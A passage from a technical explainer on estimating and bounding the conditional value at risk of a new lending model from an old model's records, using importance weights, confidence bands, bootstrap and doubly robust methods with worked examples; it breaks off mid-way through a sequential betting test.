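The proof for the mean also works here, with 1(R ≤ v) in place of R. Since the average of the indicator is F(v), the estimate is right on average at every v. Chandak and colleagues also prove that its largest error anywhere on the curve shrinks to zero as the records accumulate. Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, arrived at the same estimate independently for the case of one decision per person. (One definition in their article has the weight upside down, but their formula for the estimate is correct.)

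In the two-label example, F̂(0) averages 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and F̂(10) averages 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. These averages match the new model's true distribution, which has a CVaR of 10.

Here is the calculation for five records with different features, sorted by cost:

| Cost R | Probability under old model | Probability under new model | Weight ρ | Share ρ/5 | F̂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
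| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

To estimate the CVaR at α = 0.1, the lender adds up the shares in the table, starting with the worst record, until they reach 0.1. The applicant who lost 20 units supplies 0.04 and the one who lost 10 supplies the other 0.06, so the estimate is (0.04 × 20 + 0.06 × 10) / 0.1 = 14. Without weights it would be 20, the loss on the worst record. If the lender instead took the CVaR of the products ρR, which are 0, 1, 7.5, 5 and 4, the result would be 7.5, from an applicant who lost only 5 units.

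The same estimate follows from putting weights into the minimum formula for CVaR:

t + (1/(αn)) × Σ ρᵢ × max(Rᵢ − t, 0)

Here t is the loss at which the shares, counted from the worst record, reach α. In the example t is 10, and the formula gives 10 + (0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 14. Chandak and colleagues give this version in an appendix, written for rewards instead of losses. The simpler version in their main text includes the full share of the record at the cut-off. For the five records it would give (0.04 × 20 + 0.10 × 10) / 0.1 = 18, because it adds up the losses of 14 per cent of people and divides by 10 per cent. It is meant for continuous distributions, and a set of records is discrete, so the lender should use the version in the appendix.

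### Totals above and below 1

The curve in the table stops at 0.90, although a distribution function should reach 1. The weights average 1 over all the records that the old model could have produced, but not in every sample. With ten records from the two-label example, the old model would choose label 1 five times on average. If it chooses label 1 four times, the shares add up to (4 × 0.2 + 6 × 1.8) / 10 = 1.16. If it chooses label 1 six times, they add up to 0.84.

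When the total isn't 1, the estimate depends on whether the lender counts from the smallest loss or the largest. In the sample with four losers, F̂(0) is 1.08, which would mean that 108 per cent of applicants lose nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest capping the curve at 1. The tail would then be empty and the estimated CVaR would be 0, even though four of the ten applicants lost 10 units. If the lender counts from the largest loss instead, the losers have a share of 0.08, and the estimated CVaR is 0.08 × 10 / 0.1 = 8.

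Both ways of counting are right on average, but with 1,000 records, the estimated share of losers is typically off by 0.003 when the lender counts from the worst record and by 0.028 when it counts from the best. The formulas in Chandak and colleagues' article count from the worst outcome because they take the smallest rewards first. To keep this advantage when working with costs, a lender has to apply the formulas to −R rather than substitute costs for rewards.

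Even with this precaution, the CVaR estimate is biased, although the curve is not. In the two-label example, the estimated share of losers is sometimes above 0.1 and sometimes below. The CVaR estimate can't exceed 10, which it reaches when losers fill the tail, but it falls below 10 whenever the estimated share is below 0.1. With ten records, the estimate averages 8.8. More generally, it tends to be too low because the lender fits t to its own records, as with the sample CVaR. Very small samples can be an exception, since all the shares together may not reach α. The bias shrinks as the number of records grows.

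### When old records are more informative than a trial

Reweighted records can give a more accurate estimate than records from the new model. In the two-label example, the old model harmed half of its applicants, so the lender has plenty of data on a harm that would be rare under the new model. If the lender tried the new model on 1,000 applicants, its estimate of the share of losers would typically be off by 0.009, three times the error from the reweighted records.

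The advantage disappears if the new model causes the harm more often. If the old model chose label 1 a tenth of the time and the new one would choose it half the time, label 1 has a weight of 5, and the typical error is 0.047, compared with 0.016 in a trial. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the lender would need nine times as many old records to match the trial.

Huang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into three parts, which come from randomness in the outcomes, in who applies, and in the old model's predictions. The last part can become very large when the old model rarely made predictions that the new one makes often.

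### Self-normalised weights

A common remedy for totals other than 1 is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

F̄(v) = Σ ρᵢ × 1(Rᵢ ≤ v) / Σ ρᵢ

For the five records, the lender divides by the sum of the weights, 4.5, instead of by 5, and the CVaR estimate rises from 14 to 14.4. These *self-normalised* weights always produce a curve that ends at 1, and the lender gets the same result counting from either end.

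Self-normalised weights often reduce the error too, but not always. When the new model chooses label 1 more often than the old one, self-normalising lowers the typical error in the share of losers from 0.047 to about 0.026. In the original example, it raises the error from 0.003 to 0.006, because fluctuations in the large weights of people who lost nothing now affect the estimated share of losers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, which turned two classification datasets into records of decisions, self-normalised weights estimated the distribution function at least as well as ordinary ones. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) still presents both ordinary and self-normalised weights.

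Dividing by the total weight biases the curve itself. Chandak and colleagues show this with a single record, whose weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The estimate is then that applicant's outcome, which on average describes the old model. With more records, the bias towards the old model shrinks and eventually vanishes. In a small sample, however, it makes a new model that is more harmful than the old one look less harmful than it is, which is the mistake the lender most wants to avoid. Bounds that assume an unbiased estimate also no longer apply.

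### Predictions that the old model never made

Suppose that the old model always predicted default for 4 per cent of applicants and the new one would always predict repayment for them. Their records get a weight of 0, because the new model would never make the recorded prediction, and no other records show what would happen to them. The shares then add up to 0.96 on average. When the lender counts from the worst record, it implicitly assumes that none of these applicants would be in the tail. If losses can reach 20 units, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as much as 0.04 × 20 / 0.1 = 8 units higher than the estimate. If the missing group made up a tenth of applicants or more, the lender could not rule out a CVaR of 20 from the records.

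Self-normalising the weights hides the gap because it amounts to assuming that the missing people resemble everyone else. The lender should therefore check the sum of the weights before dividing by it. Since the lender knows both models, it can also directly identify the applicants for whom the new model would make a prediction that the old one never made.

Statisticians say that the old model lacks *support* for such predictions. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning from records with this defect can fail badly. The extreme case is a deterministic old model, such as a rule that approves everyone with a credit score above 650. If the new model is deterministic too, each weight is 1 where the two models agree and 0 where they disagree, so the lender again drops everyone on whom the models differ. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under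 Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which studies systems that order lists of items, all existing estimators fail drastically when the old model is deterministic because they depend on randomness in its choices.

Other methods can still give the lender some information. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses people close to the decision boundary. Applicants who score 649 and 651 are nearly alike, so comparing their outcomes indicates what approval does to people at the cut-off. It indicates much less about applicants who score 500, unless approval affects them in the same way. A lender that has used several models can also pool their records if it knows every model in full. Only one of the old models then needs to have had a chance of making each of the new model's predictions.

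A popular alternative is to leave out people for whom records are lacking, or to cap their weights. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that these remedies stabilise the estimate but typically change the population it describes. This is particularly risky for CVaR, because the people left out are those the new model treats most differently, and they may well be among the worst-affected tenth.

Weber and colleagues regard the support condition as trivially satisfied, because standard stochastic classifiers give every label a positive probability. Any positive probability is enough for the proof, but the estimate can be nearly useless if that probability is very small. Suppose the old model chose a harmful label with a probability of 0.0001 and the new one would choose it half the time. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 records contain no case of this label, so the lender would conclude that the new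 model harms nobody. If a sample contains one case, that case has a weight of 5,000, and the estimated share of people harmed is 500 per cent. The estimates average to the true share of 50 per cent over all possible samples, but no single sample gives an estimate close to it.

Weber and colleagues respond to the general worry about large weights. Their setting has one decision per person, so weights don't multiply. Their algorithm also tends to reject models that differ greatly from the old one, because large weights widen the confidence intervals. They saw no problems with high variance in their experiments. But a t-test can only respond to large weights that occur in the sample. In the nine samples out of ten without the harmful label, every weighted cost is 0 and the interval has no width. The shares then add up to about 0.5 instead of 1, which would alert a lender that checked the total.

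The lender can prevent the problem by building enough randomness into the model it deploys today. If every label has a probability of at least 0.05, no weight can exceed 20. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that choosing uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error if nothing is known about the outcomes or the policies to be evaluated later. Any prior knowledge makes a less random policy preferable. The paper's running example is a content platform, where choosing uniformly at random would mean showing users items they are unlikely to want. The harm is more serious for a lender, since random approvals would give loans to people who probably can't repay them.

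### Human decisions

For each record, the calculation requires only the probability of the prediction the old model made, so the lender can save that number with the record. Loan officers don't record this probability, but the lender can estimate it from their decisions, for instance by fitting a model that predicts approval from the applicant's file. The lender can then use the estimate in the denominator of the weight.

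Errors in the estimated approval probabilities carry over to the CVaR. If officers approved 5 per cent of one kind of applicant and the lender's estimate is 10 per cent, the approved applicants get half the weight they should have. If those applicants also suffer the worst losses, the estimated CVaR will be too low. Such errors disappear given enough records and a suitable model of the officers' decisions, but in a finite sample they bias the reweighted curve. Chandak and colleagues' proof that their bounds hold with probability 1 − δ requires an unbiased curve, so when the probabilities are unknown, their bounds are only approximate.

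Estimated probabilities can give more accurate results than the true ones. In the sample with four losers out of ten, the old model chose label 1 in 40 per cent of cases, although its true probability of doing so was 0.5. A lender that used the observed 0.4 would give each loser a weight of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and everyone else 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The losers' weighted share would then be 0.1 and the CVaR exactly 10, whereas the true probabilities led to an estimate of 8. Using the observed frequencies corrects for this sample having too few losers by chance.

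*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect for average outcomes in sequences of decisions. It shows that estimating the old policy from people's past histories lowers the variance in large samples, and lowers it further as the histories get longer, but increases the bias in small samples. An estimate that is usually closer to the truth still doesn't restore the guarantee.

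### Hidden causes

Estimated probabilities fail completely if the officers acted on something that isn't in the files. Suppose a large group of applicants have identical files, but half are about to lose their jobs, and the officers learn which ones in conversation. They approve 95 per cent of the applicants with secure jobs and 5 per cent of the others. An approved applicant who loses her job loses 10 units of savings, and nobody else loses anything.

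The lender now considers a model that would approve everyone with this file. Half of them would lose 10 units, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 10. In the records, officers approved half the group, so the lender estimates an approval probability of 0.5 and gives each approved applicant a weight of 2. Only 2.5 per cent of the group were approved and then lost their jobs. With a weight of 2 they count as 5 per cent, so the estimated CVaR is 5.

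More records would only make the lender more certain of the wrong figure. The officers' knowledge is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the decision and the outcome. To remove its effect, the lender has to observe it or make a further assumption about how strongly it influenced decisions.

Known probabilities solve this problem even if the confounder remains hidden. If each officer had recorded the actual chance of approval, the approved applicants who lost their jobs would each have a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20, and together they would count as the correct 2.5 × 20 = 50 per cent of the group. Chandak and colleagues mention an automated lender whose old model used race or gender, which the new one may not use. The new model's designers may not be able to see these attributes, but the saved probabilities reflect them.

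For the same reason, the method still works when officers sometimes override a model's prediction, as long as they treat both models' predictions alike. The model draws its prediction at random given the features, and whatever the officers do next is part of the prediction's effect.

### Weights over a sequence of decisions

A model that sets a customer's credit limit every month makes 24 decisions in two years, and her savings at the end depend on all of them. Her record's weight is the product of the 24 monthly ratios. Suppose that every month the old model was equally likely to raise the limit or leave it unchanged, and the new model would leave it unchanged with a probability of 0.9. The ratio is then 1.8 for each month the old model left the limit unchanged and 0.2 for each month it raised it. A customer whose limit the old model raised in 12 of the 24 months has a weight of about 0.000005,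 while one whose limit it never raised has a weight of about 1.3 million. Almost every record therefore has a negligible effect on the estimate, which depends mostly on rare records that the data probably won't include.

Jiang and Li note that the variance of such estimates easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They describe a partial remedy for the mean. A customer's loss in March can't depend on decisions made in April, so the lender can weight it by the ratios up to March alone and then add up the months. This doesn't work for CVaR, because whether a customer belongs to the worst tenth depends on her total loss, which nobody knows until the last month. Chandak and colleagues therefore use the full product of the ratios, and write that the exponential growth may be unavoidable when outcomes can depend on the whole past.

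The method can still work for small changes. The variance depends largely on the average squared weight. If the new model left the limit alone with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, that average would be about 2.6 after 24 months instead of 143,000.

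## High-confidence bounds for a model that has not been deployed

To approve a new model, the lender needs an upper bound on the model's CVaR as well as a reweighted estimate. If the records came from the new model, the lender could start from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the whole distribution function at once. But that inequality assumes a curve that rises by the same amount at every record and ends at 1, and a reweighted curve does neither. Chandak and colleagues instead compute separate confidence bounds at a few points and join them into a *confidence band*, a pair of curves that enclose the whole distribution function with probability at least 1 − δ.

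### A band from a few points

In the earlier example, the new model would leave the savings rate unchanged for 60 per cent of applicants and lower it by 2 points for 28 per cent, by 10 points for 7 per cent and by 30 points for 5 per cent, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20. Nobody can lose more than 30 points, and no weight exceeds 2. The lender has 10,000 old records, and we assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the reweighted shares match the true ones.

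In terms of costs, the lender begins by picking a few *key points*, which are levels of loss such as 0, 2 and 10 points. For each key point κ and each record, it calculates

X = ρ × 1(R > κ)

This is the record's weight if the applicant lost more than κ, and 0 otherwise. The mean of X is the share of applicants who would lose more than κ under the new model. Since X always lies between 0 and 2, any standard confidence bound for the mean of a bounded quantity will do. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by no more than

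M × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where M is the width of the range, here 2.

To keep the probability that any of the three bounds fails to at most δ, the lender allows each a failure probability of δ/3. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 2 × √(ln 60 / 20,000) = 0.0286. The bounds at the key points also cover the values between them, because the share of applicants who lose more than v never rises as v rises. For example, the limit on the share who lose more than 2 points also applies to the share who lose more than any amount between 2 and 10.

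| Key point κ | Estimated share losing more than κ | Upper limit on the share | Losses to which the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.4286 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.1486 | 2 to 10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0786 | 10 to 30 |

Many distributions respect these limits. The one with the largest CVaR has as many people above each level of loss as the limits allow. For losses between 0 and b, another way to write the CVaR is

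CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ min(Pr(R > v), α) dv, with v running from 0 to b

so the upper bound is (2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.0786) / 0.1 = 25.7, compared with a true CVaR of 20.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/3, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ, even if the failures are correlated. If none fails, the true share of people above every level of loss is within the limits, so the true CVaR can't exceed the largest CVaR that the limits allow. The bias in the reweighted estimate of CVaR doesn't affect this result, because the proof uses only the estimates of the shares, which are unbiased.

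The same argument covers every other measure that the lender calculates from the band. If the band's limits hold, the bounds on the mean, the median and the CVaR at every tail level are all correct. In the example, the mean is at most 2 × 0.4286 + 8 × 0.1486 + 20 × 0.0786 = 3.62 points, against a true value of 2.76. The lender can state that the mean is at most 3.62 and the CVaR at most 25.7, with a single failure probability of 0.05 for both. If it had computed the two bounds by unrelated methods, it would have had to divide δ between them.

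### Where to put the key points

The bound depends on where the key points are. If the lender chose 0, 5 and 15 instead, the bound would rise from 25.7 to 26.8, because the limit for losses above 5 points would apply up to 15, although few applicants lose more than 10. Adding key points closes such gaps but leaves less of δ for each one. With Hoeffding's inequality, using ten key points instead of three widens each margin by only about 14 per cent.

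The lender mustn't try out different key points on the records it uses for the bound, since it could then pick the ones at which chance made the losses look rare. Chandak and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the records to choose the key points. They use about ln n key points, or nine for 10,000 records, and run an optimisation program to search for the positions and the division of δ that minimise the area inside the band. During the search, they calculate each margin using the number of records in the other 95 per cent. Any key points chosen in this way give a valid band, even if the search doesn't find the best ones.

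Minimising the area may not give a lender the lowest bound on CVaR. In the example, the limits at 0 and 2 points contribute nothing to the CVaR bound, because more than a tenth of applicants exceed those losses. If the lender assigned all of δ to the key point at 10, the CVaR bound would fall to 24.9, but the bound on the mean would rise to 11.5, because the lender would have no limit on the number of people with small losses. Chandak and colleagues describe this kind of tailoring in an appendix, but they minimised the area in their experiments.

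Hoeffding's inequality also requires a maximum weight, and its margin grows in proportion to that maximum. Chandak and colleagues replace it with a method that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015 for quantities that are usually small but occasionally very large. That line of work also lets the lender cap the weights instead of knowing their maximum. The share of applicants who lose *at most* κ is the mean of ρ × 1(R ≤ κ). Capping the weights can only lower this mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true share. Subtracting that bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the share who lose more than κ. However, this approach requires the lender to count from the smallest loss, which can be much less accurate.

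### Tests in three simulators

Chandak and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings:

- A simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which each episode is one day and the policy sets two parameters of a formula for insulin doses before meals.
- A recommender system that chooses which item to show a user.
- A grid across which an agent moves in eight directions with only partial information about its position, with records from two old policies.

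In each case, the new policy was close to the best possible one, and the old policy was a mixture of the new one and random choice. The experiments used 30 trials with δ = 0.05.

The bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data to tighten than the bound on the median, since both measures depend heavily on the tails. For the mean, the band did about as well as a bound designed for the mean alone. For the variance, it often needed only a tenth as many records as a specialised bound. The specialised bound squares a weighted average, which worsens the problems that large weights cause, and the band avoids this because it never squares a weight in forming its estimate. So a user who cares about only one measure doesn't necessarily need more data with the band than with a specialised bound.

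The tests were favourable to reweighting in one respect. If the old policy follows the new one half of the time and otherwise chooses at random, it makes each of the new policy's choices with at least half the new policy's probability, so no single decision can have a weight above 2. A lender whose old model was not designed with its successor in mind could face much larger weights. Thirty trials are also too few to check a 95 per cent guarantee. A valid method may fail once or twice in 30 trials, and a method that fails twice as often as promised could easily do the same, so confidence in the guarantee has to come from the proof.

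### Resampling the records

Chandak and colleagues also offer a *bootstrap* version of their bounds. The lender draws n records at random from its own, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the CVaR of this new set with self-normalised weights, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the results indicates how far the original estimate might be from the truth. A standard procedure, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, uses these results to calculate an upper bound, adjusting for bias and skewness.

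In the three simulators, the bootstrap bounds were significantly tighter than the band, even though the researchers gave each of the four measures only a quarter of δ to make the comparison fair. But the bootstrap bounds are approximate, and the approximation can be poor in cases where a lender would worry about the tail.

Suppose the old model chose between two predictions with equal probability and the new one would always make one of them. Half of the records have a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 0. Suppose also that, under the new model, one applicant in 500 would lose 1,000 units and nobody else would lose anything. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.002 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 20. On average, one record in 1,000 would both show this loss and have a positive weight, and a sample of 1,000 records contains no such record 37 per cent of the time. When that happens, every resampled set also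 contains no losses with a positive weight, and the bootstrap gives an upper bound of 0, so its failure probability is at least 0.37 instead of 0.05.

A lender that relies on the bootstrap is therefore using what Thomas and colleagues call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm. Using one may be sensible if the lender has other reasons to rule out rare and severe losses.

### A bound from the minimum formula

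The minimum formula for CVaR leads to a simpler bound with a full guarantee, because any fixed t in it gives a number at or above the CVaR. With weights, this becomes

CVaR ≤ t + E[ρ × max(R − t, 0)] / α

The lender chooses t on one part of its records, for example by setting it to the reweighted VaR. On the other part, it calculates Y = ρ × max(R − t, 0) for every record, finds an upper bound on the mean of Y and puts that bound into the formula. A bad choice of t makes the final bound looser but not invalid. As with the key points, choosing t on the same records used to calculate the bound would invalidate the guarantee.

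In the bootstrap example, the weights were 2 and 0. If the new model there had the effects of model B, where 5 per cent of people lose 20 units, about 25 of 1,000 records in the second part would show a loss of 20 and have a weight of 2. With t = 0, Y is 40 for these 25 records and 0 for the others, so its mean is 1 and the estimated CVaR is 1 / 0.1 = 10, which is the true value. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 40 × 0.0387 = 1.55 to the mean, so the upper bound is 2.55 / 0.1 = 25.5. This bound is useless, because the lender already knew that nobody can lose more than 20. To lower it to 15, the lender would need about 9,600 records, or 2,400 if they came from the new model. The number is four times as large because the weights double the range of Y, and the number of records needed grows with the square of the range.

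Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious here because it takes account only of the range. It would add the same margin if half of the records had a Y of 40, although the average would then vary far more from sample to sample. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved a bound in 2009 that also uses the variance V of the sample:

mean ≤ sample mean + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

In the example, V is about 39, less than a tenth of 400, its maximum for a range of 40. With 1,000 records, the two added terms are 0.54 and 0.34, so the upper bound on CVaR is 18.8.

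The lender can also use *rejection sampling* to turn the old records into a sample of the new model's outcomes. It keeps each record with a probability equal to the record's weight divided by the maximum weight, and discards the rest. In the example, it keeps exactly the records in which the old model made the same prediction as the new one would. Because the old model chose at random, these records are equivalent to a trial of the new model on half as many people, so every bound for a model's own outcomes applies to them.

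The table compares the methods when the sample contains the expected number of losses.

| Method | Bound with 1,000 records | Bound with 10,000 records | Records needed for a bound of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum formula with Hoeffding's inequality | 20 (the known maximum) | 14.9 | 9,600 |
| Rejection sampling with an equal-width band | 20 (the known maximum) | 13.5 | 4,800 |
| Minimum formula with Maurer and Pontil's bound | 18.8 | 12.0 | 2,300 |
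| Trial of the new model with an equal-width band | 17.7 | 12.4 | 2,400 |

(The counts for the minimum formula leave out the records used to choose t, but a small share of the data is usually enough for that.)

A bound that uses the variance needs only about a quarter of the records that Hoeffding's inequality requires. With this bound, the old records are as useful as a trial that the lender analyses with an equal-width band. If the lender used this bound for the trial too, the trial would need only about 1,150 people.

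The choice between the minimum formula and the band depends on how many measures the lender wants to bound. For CVaR at one tail level, the minimum formula requires a bound on only one mean, so it can use all of δ. It also accounts for the size of each loss instead of treating all losses between two key points alike. A lender that also wants bounds on the mean or on CVaR at other tail levels has to divide δ among them, and with enough measures the band becomes the better choice.

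### From an error in the curve to an error in CVaR

Huang and colleagues, in their 2021 work on single decisions, proved a bound that resembles the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality more closely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted distribution function, capped at 1, differs from the true one at every point by no more than

ε = 4w ln(4/δ) / n + 2 × √( 2s ln(4/δ) / n )

Here w is the maximum weight and s is the average squared weight under the old model. The average squared weight is never larger than the maximum weight and is often much smaller, so a few large weights loosen this bound less than they would loosen one that uses only the maximum.

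A bound on the error in the curve also gives a bound on the error in CVaR. If losses lie between 0 and b and two distribution functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their CVaRs differ by at most bε/α, because CVaR can be computed by integrating over an interval of length b and dividing by α. This makes CVaR *Lipschitz*, with a Lipschitz constant of b/α. The mean is also Lipschitz, with a constant of b, but VaR is not, because a tiny change in the distribution can make it jump.

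A single ε gives bounds on every Lipschitz measure at once, but the bounds for CVaR are very loose. In the example with weights of 2 and 0, both w and s are 2, and the lender would need about 115,000 records for a bound of 15. Even when all weights are 1, the simpler version of Huang and colleagues' bound, which uses only w, is more than four times as wide as the classical inequality and so needs 19 times as many records to reach the same width. They write that their result subsumes the classical one. This is true of how fast the error shrinks, but not of the constants, which also affect how many records a lender needs.

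### Correcting a forecast

The same work introduced a *doubly robust* estimate of the distribution function, which combines reweighting with a forecast. The lender first fits a model G to predict how repercussions are distributed for applicants with given features after a given prediction. It could use G alone to forecast the new model's effects, but any error in G would carry over to the result. The doubly robust estimate uses the old records to correct the forecast:

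F̂(v) = the average over records of { G(v; X, π) + ρ × [ 1(R ≤ v) − G(v; X, Ŷ) ] }

G(v; X, π) is the forecast for the applicant under the new model, and the square bracket is the forecast's error for the prediction she received. The weights make the errors representative of the new model's predictions. If the lender knows the old model's probabilities and fits G on separate records, the estimate is right on average even if G is inaccurate.

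In the earlier example with two labels, an applicant who receives label 1 loses 10 units, and the new model would choose that label a tenth of the time instead of half. For the sample of ten records with four losers, reweighting alone gave a share of losers of 0.08. Suppose the lender also has a mediocre forecast that label 1 harms only 80 per cent of those who receive it. The forecast alone also gives 0.08. Each of the four losers has a weight of 0.2 and a forecast error of 0.2, so the correction adds 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016. The combined estimate is 0.096, much closer to the true 0.1, and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 8 to 9.6.

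If the lender doesn't know the old model's probabilities, it has to estimate them. The doubly robust estimate gets its name because it still approaches the truth as records accumulate if either the estimated probabilities or the forecast does.

Huang and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimate on two classification datasets, PageBlocks and OptDigits. The new model was a trained classifier, and the old model followed that classifier 10 per cent of the time and otherwise chose labels at random. Over 500 runs on PageBlocks, where the forecast was good, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as many records as reweighting to reach the same error in the distribution function. On OptDigits the forecast was poor in small samples, and the doubly robust estimate did worse than reweighting until there were about 1,000 records. The forecast alone had a competitive error in the distribution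 function on OptDigits but a relatively high error in the risk measures, including the CVaR, evidently because it was wrong in the parts of the distribution that matter for them. The test used α = 0.5, which averages over the worse half of cases, so it gives little information about small tails.

The doubly robust estimate can be better than the reweighted one, but the uniform bound that Huang and colleagues proved for it is looser, because it has to hold even for the worst possible forecast. With 10,000 records and a maximum weight of 2, it limits the error in the distribution function to 0.53, compared with 0.09 for the reweighting bound in the example. Huang and colleagues left a bound that tightens when the forecast is good as an open problem.

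For a single CVaR, the minimum formula offers a way round this. Let q(x, ŷ) be a forecast of the average excess loss above t, fitted on separate records. The lender replaces Y with

Y = q(X, π) + ρ × [ max(R − t, 0) − q(X, Ŷ) ]

where q(X, π) is the forecast averaged over the new model's predictions. This has the same mean as before, and its range is known as long as q is bounded. Maurer and Pontil's bound therefore applies, and a good forecast tightens it by lowering the variance.

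How much a forecast reduces the variance depends on why the variance was high. For model B with weights of 2 and 0, Y has a variance of 39 without a forecast. If an applicant's features don't indicate whether she will be one of the 5 per cent who lose, the best forecast is an average loss of 1 for everyone, and the variance only falls to 38. If the features identify the losers perfectly, it falls to 19, the same as in a trial of the new model. A forecast can remove the uncertainty due to the old model's random choices, but not the uncertainty about whom the lender happened to sample or about outcomes that nobody can predict. It therefore helps little when harms are rare and their victims are unpredictable.

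### Sequences of decisions

Forecasts help more when a model makes many decisions about the same person, because the weights are then multiplied together and can grow large. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the doubly robust estimate to this case. In the example of monthly credit limits, the lender would forecast the distribution of a customer's total loss at the start of each month, given what has happened so far. After the month's decision, it would compare that forecast with the next month's and multiply the difference by the product of the weights so far. The more accurate the forecasts are, the less correction they need from the large weights.

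They also proved a limit on what any method can achieve without further assumptions. In the worst case, and for large samples, the error in CVaR is at least proportional to √(s/n), where s is the average squared weight of a whole sequence. Reweighting already achieves this rate. In the credit example, s was about 143,000 after 24 months, so matching the accuracy of a trial could take on the order of 143,000 times as many records, however cleverly the lender analysed them. (The theorem also includes a factor of 1/α, which overstates the difficulty of small tails when the two models are alike. If all weights are 1, the typical error of the sample CVaR grows no faster than 1/√α.)

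In their 2022 work, Huang and colleagues also propose estimating the variance for both directions of counting at each level of loss and using the more accurate estimate there. In their experiments, the combined curve did at least as well as the curve from either direction alone. One experiment was Cliffwalk, in which an agent has to take a short path along a slippery cliff, with high costs for falling. For CVaR, counting from the high-cost end was far more accurate than counting from the low-cost end, in line with the calculation for the two-label example.

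The other experiment used the diabetes simulator, and both experiments involved 200 consecutive decisions. In both settings, the doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than every kind of reweighting, including for CVaR at α = 0.25. With very few records, the forecast alone sometimes did better than the doubly robust estimates. In Cliffwalk, though, the forecast described low costs well but high costs poorly, and high costs matter most to a lender concerned about the worst cases.

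*Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) presents a method that uses no weights and works backwards from the last decision. In the credit-limit example, the lender first fits a distribution for the loss in month 24, given the customer's situation and the limit that the old model set. For each loss recorded in month 23, it then draws the limit that the new model would set in month 24, draws a month-24 loss from the fitted distribution, and adds the two losses. It fits a distribution to these sums and repeats the procedure back to the first month. The result is a forecast of the total loss under the new model.

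The method comes with a guarantee on two conditions. The old records must cover the situations that the new model would lead to, with a constant C that measures how well they do so. And the family of distributions from which the lender chooses must be rich enough to contain the right answer at every step, a condition known as *Bellman completeness*. If the family has N members for each of H months and no monthly loss exceeds 1 unit, then Wu and colleagues' results imply that the error in CVaR is at most

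(4 × √C × H^2.5 / α) × √( ln(NH/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n counts monthly observations.

The number of observations this bound requires grows polynomially with H rather than exponentially. If the lender follows customers for 48 months instead of 24 and C stays the same, it needs a little over eight times as many observations for the same error relative to the largest possible loss. With reweighting, the same change would raise the average squared weight in the credit example from 143,000 to about 20 billion. But the constants are again large. With C = 2, N = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for 24 months is uninformative until there are several hundred million observations.

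The lender also can't verify the conditions, which is a more serious problem. It doesn't know C, and if its family of distributions doesn't include the true one, the fitted distribution can be wrong without any sign of it in the calculation. Reweighting instead relies on probabilities that the lender recorded itself. For an algorithm that has to guarantee its results, this difference matters more than how fast the error shrinks.

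Wu and colleagues measured how well several methods recovered a distribution after 20 decisions. Their best version had a *total variation distance* from the truth of 0.039, compared with 0.603 for a popular alternative based on quantiles. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event, so 0.039 is a close fit overall. But for CVaR at α = 0.1, an error of 0.039 could affect 39 per cent of the tail if all of it fell there. They didn't report CVaR, so it is unclear where the errors fell.

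### Checking the records as they arrive

All the bounds so far assume that the lender fixes the number of records in advance. In practice, two-year outcomes arrive month by month. If the lender recomputes the bound each time and approves the model as soon as the bound drops below τ, the overall failure probability can be well above δ, because the bound can fail at each computation.

One remedy is to give the k-th look a failure probability of δ / (k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ however many looks there are, because the sum 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ... approaches 1. The lender can then use any of the earlier bounds and stop when it likes, but each later look must meet a stricter confidence level. With δ = 0.05, the tenth look has a failure probability of 0.00045.

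A more economical method treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the lender wants to show that the CVaR is at most τ = 15. If it were higher, the minimum formula implies that the mean of ρ × max(R − t, 0) would exceed α(τ − t) for every t. With t = 0, the mean of Y would exceed 1.5. The lender starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each record by

1 + λ × (1.5 − Y)

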